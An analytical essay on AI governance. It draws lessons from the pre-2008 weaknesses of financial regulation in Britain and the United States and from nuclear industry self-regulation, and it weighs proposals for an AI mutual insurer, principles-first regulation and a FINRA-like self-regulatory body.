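The United States had a similar problem. In 2004 the SEC created a voluntary programme for supervising entire investment-banking groups, including parts it had not previously regulated. A bank that joined could use its own risk models, instead of the SEC's standard method, to calculate the capital of its brokerage business. The SEC directly supervised five groups under the programme: Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

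Bear Stearns ran out of willing lenders in March 2008, and JP Morgan bought it with financial support from the Federal Reserve. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), Bear Stearns had been meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. The programme did not limit leverage, which is how much a bank borrows relative to its capital.

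SEC staff had also known about many of the dangers. Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its own internal limits allowed, and its risk managers at times lacked expertise in these securities. The staff neither made the bank reduce its holdings nor pushed it hard enough to improve its risk management. The SEC had admitted Bear Stearns to the programme before finishing its inspection. The Inspector General did not claim that any of this caused the collapse.

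By late September 2008, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC ended its voluntary supervision programme. SEC chairman Christopher Cox said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". The SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) mainly blamed the banks' freedom to leave the programme and the SEC's lack of legal authority over them.

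That freedom probably made the SEC's staff more timid. But it doesn't explain why they approved a bank before they had finished inspecting it, or why a bank could meet the capital requirements and still fail within days. If membership had been mandatory, the same people would have been enforcing the same requirements.

### How much were principles to blame?

The crisis also hit countries with detailed rules. The United States had a reputation for rule-heavy financial regulation, but its banks fared no better than Britain's. Black describes the crisis as a global experiment in regulatory methods and concludes that "All of them failed at least once."

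The FSA could also be demanding when it wanted to be. Its Treating Customers Fairly programme, which covered sales to the public, rested almost entirely on the principle of the same name. The FSA turned this principle into six outcomes. For example, customers had to receive clear information and suitable advice, and firms could not make it unreasonably hard to complain or switch provider. Firms had to produce evidence that they were achieving these outcomes at every stage, from product design to after-sales service. They also had to send mystery shoppers to check on their own sales staff.

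The FSA questioned what firms said about themselves. When some firms offered surveys of satisfied customers as evidence, it objected that people could be happy with an unsuitable product because they didn't understand it.

The FSA could be this strict partly because ordinary customers vote, and because high-street banking could not easily move to New York. It was much gentler with wholesale banking, which could move. Black therefore suggests that the FSA's problem may have been that it was not principles-based *enough*. This is partly right, but it risks defining principles-based regulation by its best example. The FSA's strictness also doesn't show that the programme worked. Black wrote in 2008 that it was too early to say whether it had reduced mis-selling, and British banks later paid tens of billions of pounds in compensation for mis-sold payment protection insurance, much of it sold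 before or during the programme.

Cristie Ford, a Canadian law professor, makes a broader defence. Ford blames regulators who were too weak, or too trusting, to challenge the banks, and argues that principles can work if three conditions hold:

- Regulators need enough staff, information and expertise to act as a counterweight to the industry.
- Regulation has to deal with the complexity of modern finance, which may mean using fixed numerical rules for essentials such as bank capital.
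- Regulators need more varied perspectives and more independence from the industry, to protect them from conflicts of interest, groupthink and too much faith in markets.

There is good evidence that the first condition did not hold. Ford notes that an important FSA banking division lost about twenty staff between 2004 and 2008, and that the American programme had only seven people overseeing five investment banks. Ford cites Canada in support of fixed capital rules. Canada had relatively high capital requirements and a cap on banks' assets relative to their capital, and its banks came through the crisis comparatively well.

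The third condition is harder to test. Ford argues that regulators and bankers moved in the same circles and shared the same assumptions, which would explain why so few regulators questioned the banks' models. But it would be much harder to show that a more varied group would have done so.

Ford's diagnosis seems mostly right, but it should worry supporters of principles. A regulator that relies on principles has to argue with each firm about what those principles require, so it needs skilled staff and the confidence to overrule well-paid experts. If a government won't pay for that, or presses the regulator to be lenient, cruder rules may be safer. Ford partly agrees that even imperfect fixed rules can be more valuable where regulators have no forceful say in what principles mean, because firms will then interpret them to suit themselves.

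### What changed after the crisis

The FSA kept its eleven principles but stopped trusting banks' descriptions of themselves. It called the new approach "intensive supervision" and began to question senior managers' decisions as well as their procedures.

The FSA, for example, had always approved people for senior jobs, but it had mostly checked their records for convictions, including driving offences. After the crisis it began interviewing candidates about their competence. Black reports that the FSA held 332 interviews between October 2008 and January 2010 and rejected 25 applicants. It also increased its supervisory staff by 30%.

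The FSA's fines rose by 53% in 2009–10. Under a policy announced in March 2010, a fine could reach 20% of a firm's revenue from the relevant business, or 40% of an individual's pay from the relevant job. The FSA also became more willing to punish senior people at large institutions. These figures measure the regulator's effort, not whether the banks became safer.

The government abolished the FSA anyway. In 2013 it made the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority responsible for banks' financial soundness and the FCA responsible for their conduct. Britain has since gone a long way back toward regulating conduct by broad outcomes. The FCA says on its website that it is committed to "more principles-based regulation", and in July 2023 it brought in the Consumer Duty, which added a twelfth principle that firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

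The Consumer Duty applies this principle to the design and price of products, the information customers receive and the support they get afterwards. It resembles Treating Customers Fairly but deals more directly with whether a product is worth its price. Firms must monitor the results for customers, and their boards must review those results at least once a year. The FCA has kept the broad language of the FSA's principles but requires much more proof that firms follow them.

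Regulation of banks' financial soundness, by contrast, has moved toward specific rules. British banks must now meet numerical minimums for leverage and liquidity as well as capital, which is broadly consistent with Ford's second condition.

Guidance written by industry has also largely disappeared. The FCA lists only nine confirmed pieces, and eight have expired. The ninth, by commercial radio's trade body, covers radio advertisements for car brands' financial offers.

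The political pressure that Turner described has partly returned, this time in law. Since 2023 both regulators have had a secondary duty to support Britain's economic growth and international competitiveness.

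## What do AI governance writers take from the two cases, and do the comparisons hold?

### Who draws on nuclear power

Much of the writing that compares AI with nuclear technology is about bombs and arms control. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four subjects: the technology's early years, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. INPO belongs under domestic safety regulation.

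Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study INPO, but it doesn't justify copying INPO's model for AI.

Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, cites Rees and builds a detailed proposal on the nuclear case. Others use the nuclear example more loosely. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026) echoes Rees's title by calling the largest AI firms "hostages of one another", and offers nuclear self-regulation as a blueprint. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) lists the nuclear utilities alongside FINRA and the power grid's standards body as models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, treats Three Mile Island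 mainly as a warning that one disaster could lose the whole AI industry the public's trust.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) uses regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories to compare AI with aviation and nuclear power. It draws four lessons from each industry and makes five recommendations for industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can make good use of AI companies' expertise and resources. INPO's record supports this, but INPO was only loosely voluntary. A utility that left would have had trouble getting insurance, and the NRC would still have inspected its plants.

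### Trout's mutual insurer

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants AI developers to police one another through their insurance. The model's developer alone would be liable for an event that caused a catastrophic loss, or easily could have, whether or not the developer was at fault. The law would cap that liability well above what the developer could pay by itself and require it to buy insurance.

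Without insurance, liability gives a developer too little reason to be careful, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If $10 billion in damages would bankrupt a company, it has no more financial reason to prevent $100 billion in damage than to prevent $10 billion. An insurance premium also turns a distant, uncertain loss into a bill the company has to pay now. Trout thinks this matters especially in AI, since the company that builds powerful systems fastest may well be the one that most underestimates the danger.

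Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* why shared fate isn't enough. A careless developer could ruin the whole industry's reputation but would suffer only part of the damage, so each company has more reason to want its rivals to be careful than to be careful itself. Good intentions wouldn't solve the problem either, because the more developers judge for themselves whether a dangerous model is safe to release, the more likely it is that at least one of them gets it wrong.

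Trout proposes a mutual insurer owned by the major developers. They would vote for its board, which would give each of them some say over how the others behaved. The mutual could inspect its members, charge riskier ones more and refuse to cover the worst. The proposal is modeled on NEIL, the utilities' mutual, which requires INPO membership. Trout doubts that AI companies would do this unprompted, so the proposal includes a law that would require them to insure against catastrophes and bar each company from using an insurer that it alone owned.

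The historical evidence for mutuals is suggestive but thin. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurers, already covered utilities' liability before 1979, but that didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Since 1975 the Price-Anderson Act had also made utilities share the cost of one another's accidents, but they didn't start policing one another. Trout infers that a mutual with premiums paid in advance works better. But NEIL and INPO were both founded after the accident, so the shock of it could explain just as well why utilities began policing one another.

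Trout also exaggerates INPO's power at Peach Bottom. He writes in the 2025 paper that INPO brought down the utility's top executives by leaking damning information to the NRC. But the company's own president forwarded INPO's letter, and the NRC had shut the plant more than nine months earlier. Elsewhere, Trout acknowledges that the NRC's power over licenses is an important check.

NEIL insures utilities against damage to their own plants, which they would want to insure anyway, whereas Trout's AI mutual would mainly cover harm to other people. A developer whose model helps somebody attack a power grid still has the model, so it has more reason than a utility does to look for the cheapest policy the law allows.

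Thomas doubts that insurers could do the job alone. Private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. Cybersecurity insurers have recently reduced their customers' risks, after decades of failure, but mostly by insisting on long-standing precautions such as prompt software updates. Thomas concludes that insurance is better at eliminating the worst practices than at finding the best ones. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance for AI agents, though the company did not fund the research.)

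### Do AI developers meet the conditions that helped INPO?

| Condition | Nuclear operators in the 1980s | Frontier AI developers in 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | A second accident could have closed every reactor | A disaster could bring stricter rules for all, but AI would be hard to give up | Partial |
| Little competition between members | Mostly regional monopolies | Rivals for the same customers and investors | Poor |
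| Similar technology | Similar reactors that changed slowly | Similar methods, but rapidly changing models | Partial |
| Agreed measures of safety | Shutdowns, outages and INPO's ratings | No settled way to measure dangerous capabilities | Poor |
| Strong public regulator | The NRC could shut a plant | No American agency with a clear, standing power to block unsafe models | Poor |
| Candor under confidentiality | Private reports, which became franker over time | Early attempts at sharing incidents | Largely untested |

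There is some evidence that AI companies share a fate. The American government restricted Anthropic's models in 2026 and then put similar pressure on OpenAI. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies over safety incidents. But investigating two companies' conduct is different from punishing one for the other's accident. The government's restrictions were also much milder than closing an industry, and it lifted them for both companies after informal talks.

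Trout adds a reason to doubt that AI companies would all suffer after a disaster. Governments increasingly see AI as essential to the economy and national security, so they might rescue the industry instead of shutting it down. A company that expects to be rescued has less reason to police its rivals.

Competition is a bigger problem. Bhardwaj says that if one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. This is almost the opposite of what Rees meant by hostages. A utility in Detroit feared an accident in Pennsylvania, but it didn't lose customers when the Pennsylvania plant cut corners. An AI company can lose customers to a rival that cuts corners, which gives it a reason to do the same.

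Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and Thomas reports that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by shortening its safety tests before release. Meta's chief executive reportedly opposed a joint standards body, whereas every American nuclear utility had joined INPO by the end of its first full year. In a report on seven American security compliance regimes, including the nuclear industry's, RAND also questions whether self-regulation is adequate when AI companies are competing.

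The technology is a closer match. Reactors were similar enough that Davis-Besse's faulty valve should have been a warning to Three Mile Island. AI companies also build their models in broadly similar ways, so a weakness in one model may well exist in another. But AI models change faster than reactors. Thomas expects that rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. A general-purpose model can also fail in many more ways than a reactor, which has one main job.

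INPO could compare plants partly because everybody could count their shutdowns. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish them. Results come without a measure of their uncertainty, and a certificate may be out of date once the developer changes the model. A similar body for AI could still gather chief executives and rank their companies, but an executive with a bad ranking could reasonably dispute the test.

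The most important difference may be that AI lacks a regulator like the NRC, which INPO needed even in its best-documented success. Trout and Gunningham both stress that self-regulation works better under a constant threat of government action. AI companies face such a threat, but the export controls that stopped Anthropic's models were improvised. A company can't easily tell what conduct would trigger the next intervention, so the threat is a poor incentive to adopt any particular safety measure.

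It's too early to say how frank AI companies would be with one another. The Frontier Model Forum says channels for sharing safety information are still at an early stage, and it looks to nuclear power and aviation for lessons. Companies now have to consider that a regulator could subpoena what they write down, and avoid breaking competition law. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article that broadly favors self-regulation, identifies antitrust as the main legal limit on it.

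Secrecy would also harm outsiders more in AI than in nuclear power. *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot's response on CircleID to a proposed AI incident reporting system, asks whether withholding a finding for safety reasons would protect the company that failed or the users still exposed. INPO could keep its ratings private while the NRC ran its own inspections. AI has no such inspections, so the public would depend much more on the companies' private body.

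### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues apply the debate over financial regulation to AI. They propose that governments start mostly with broad principles and probably move toward specific rules over time. A principle might be that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. The choice between principles and rules can differ for each safety practice, and they examine nine practices, including model evaluations and the protection of model weights.

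Schuett and colleagues favor principles at first because nobody yet understands the risks well and safety methods are still new. A detailed rule could soon be out of date, and developers are in the best position to invent better methods. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, so they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies apply the principles, and governments to build up regulators' expertise urgently.

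In their introduction, Schuett and colleagues cite papers that Black and Ford published in 2008, before the main post-mortems on the financial crisis. Even so, their proposal addresses much of the later criticism. Ford said that principles need a regulator with enough staff and expertise to stand up to the industry, and Schuett and colleagues ask for one. Ford also wanted fixed rules for essentials such as bank capital, and Schuett and colleagues accept that some AI requirements could be rules from the start. A duty to report serious incidents would be a good candidate for such a rule, because a government can require reports before it knows how to make a model safe.

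Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, yet their proposal needs those regulators to supervise closely from the beginning, while they are still learning. They try to resolve this by assuming that a regulator can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than it can write detailed rules. That is plausible, but the FSA relied on roughly the same assumption. Good judgement is also not enough, since the SEC's staff saw many of the dangers at Bear Stearns and did little about them. The main recommendations also don't address political pressure on regulators to be lenient, which was a large part of the FSA's trouble.

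In their safety framework laws, American states have so far adopted the principles more readily than the supervision. Schuett and colleagues say that more rules may be better if their assumptions don't hold. They assume close supervision, and that assumption failed in 2008.

### The case for an SRO

Thomas wants the industry to write binding rules under a government supervisor, mainly because of competition. If Congress required every frontier developer to join one SRO, they would all have to meet the same standard, and the law could let them cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. The SRO could also draw on the companies' knowledge and pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to let a government agency do.

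*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a detailed design for an AI SRO. Models would have to pass safety tests even for internal use. Because an SRO left alone would do best to write one acceptable set of rules and stop, the supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the industry's version was inadequate. Independent directors would outnumber industry directors, and a new director would need the support of a majority of each group.

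Thomas admits that Congress could give an ordinary regulator the same advantages. But it has never done so, though it has set up SROs for finance, the power grid and horse racing. The argument depends on what Congress is likely to pass, so it may not apply in countries where it is easier to build an expert agency.

Thomas bases the argument on evidence from American SROs and does not draw on Rees or the criticism of principles-based regulation. This omission matters because binding rules would stop companies from undercutting one another only if the SRO could detect violations and was willing to punish them. The regulators of Northern Rock and Bear Stearns had legal powers but failed to act in time.

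### Objections from the financial crisis

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (Steele, 2026) would allow a self-regulatory organization (SRO) only a limited role. Steele, a fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, worries about locking in a system that benefits a few large companies at the public's expense. The Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes Steele as saying that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework".

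Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and an SRO would at least move some of that influence into a public process. Thomas also thinks the rules would do little to keep out new competitors, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. The second point is weaker than the first, because high costs wouldn't stop developers from writing tests that suited their own models. Steele's objection applies most strongly to the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning, because it would have no government supervisor.

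Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, draw a more specific lesson from 2008. Before the crisis, banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. Nguyen and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest if AI companies fund their own evaluators. They would use only non-industry money to fund decisions about what counts as safe, but would let industry pay for shared testing tools. Thomas instead proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, to reduce any one developer's leverage over the self-regulatory organization. The levy would reduce that leverage less than it might, because Google and some other large sellers of computing power also develop AI models.

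### Government control and the Constitution

The idea of an AI SRO has divided the American right. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supported it a year after the Examiner published a case for abolishing FINRA. Two other objections come from groups that usually favor limited government.

A Cato Institute article from August 2026 argues that government control tends to grow. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said stock exchanges would lead while the government kept a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules. Cato accepts that some of this was justified, but each extra approval and appeal takes time, and speed was a main reason for choosing a self-regulatory organization.

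Thomas's own proposals show the problem. In April 2026, Thomas wanted minor rule changes to take effect immediately, with the supervisor able to suspend them later. By July, Thomas's design required the supervisor to approve every new rule, because courts don't let Congress hand regulatory power to a private body without government control. That change removed some of the promised speed before anyone had set up the SRO. To keep a politicized supervisor from taking over the drafting, Thomas would let it edit rules only on certain subjects and require it to give reasons.

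Cato would instead create several specialized bodies, each under an existing agency. A body for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The agencies would keep the power to block a model or punish a company. This would put decisions closer to existing expertise, but one model can pose both kinds of risk, and its developer would have to answer to several bodies. Cato also wants evaluators to compete, and recognizes that developers might look for the most lenient one. Minimum federal standards would help only if the government could tell when an evaluator failed to meet them.

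Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made the same argument to a court. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, officials who exercise significant federal power must be appointed through a process involving the president and Congress or, in some cases, a more limited procedure that Congress has authorized. FINRA's staff enforce federal law without being appointed in either way.

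FINRA was still operating when Morgan wrote, and the court ruling that Cato discusses was much narrower. In a preliminary ruling, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Thomas's design allows for such concerns by letting a developer appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

It does less to answer Morgan's legal objection. Thomas wants the SRO's board to be beyond the president's power of removal, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas considers this independence one of the SRO's main advantages, but Morgan argues that it makes such a body illegal. A voluntary body that only published tests and advice would be much less vulnerable to legal challenge, but it could not stop a company that ignored it.
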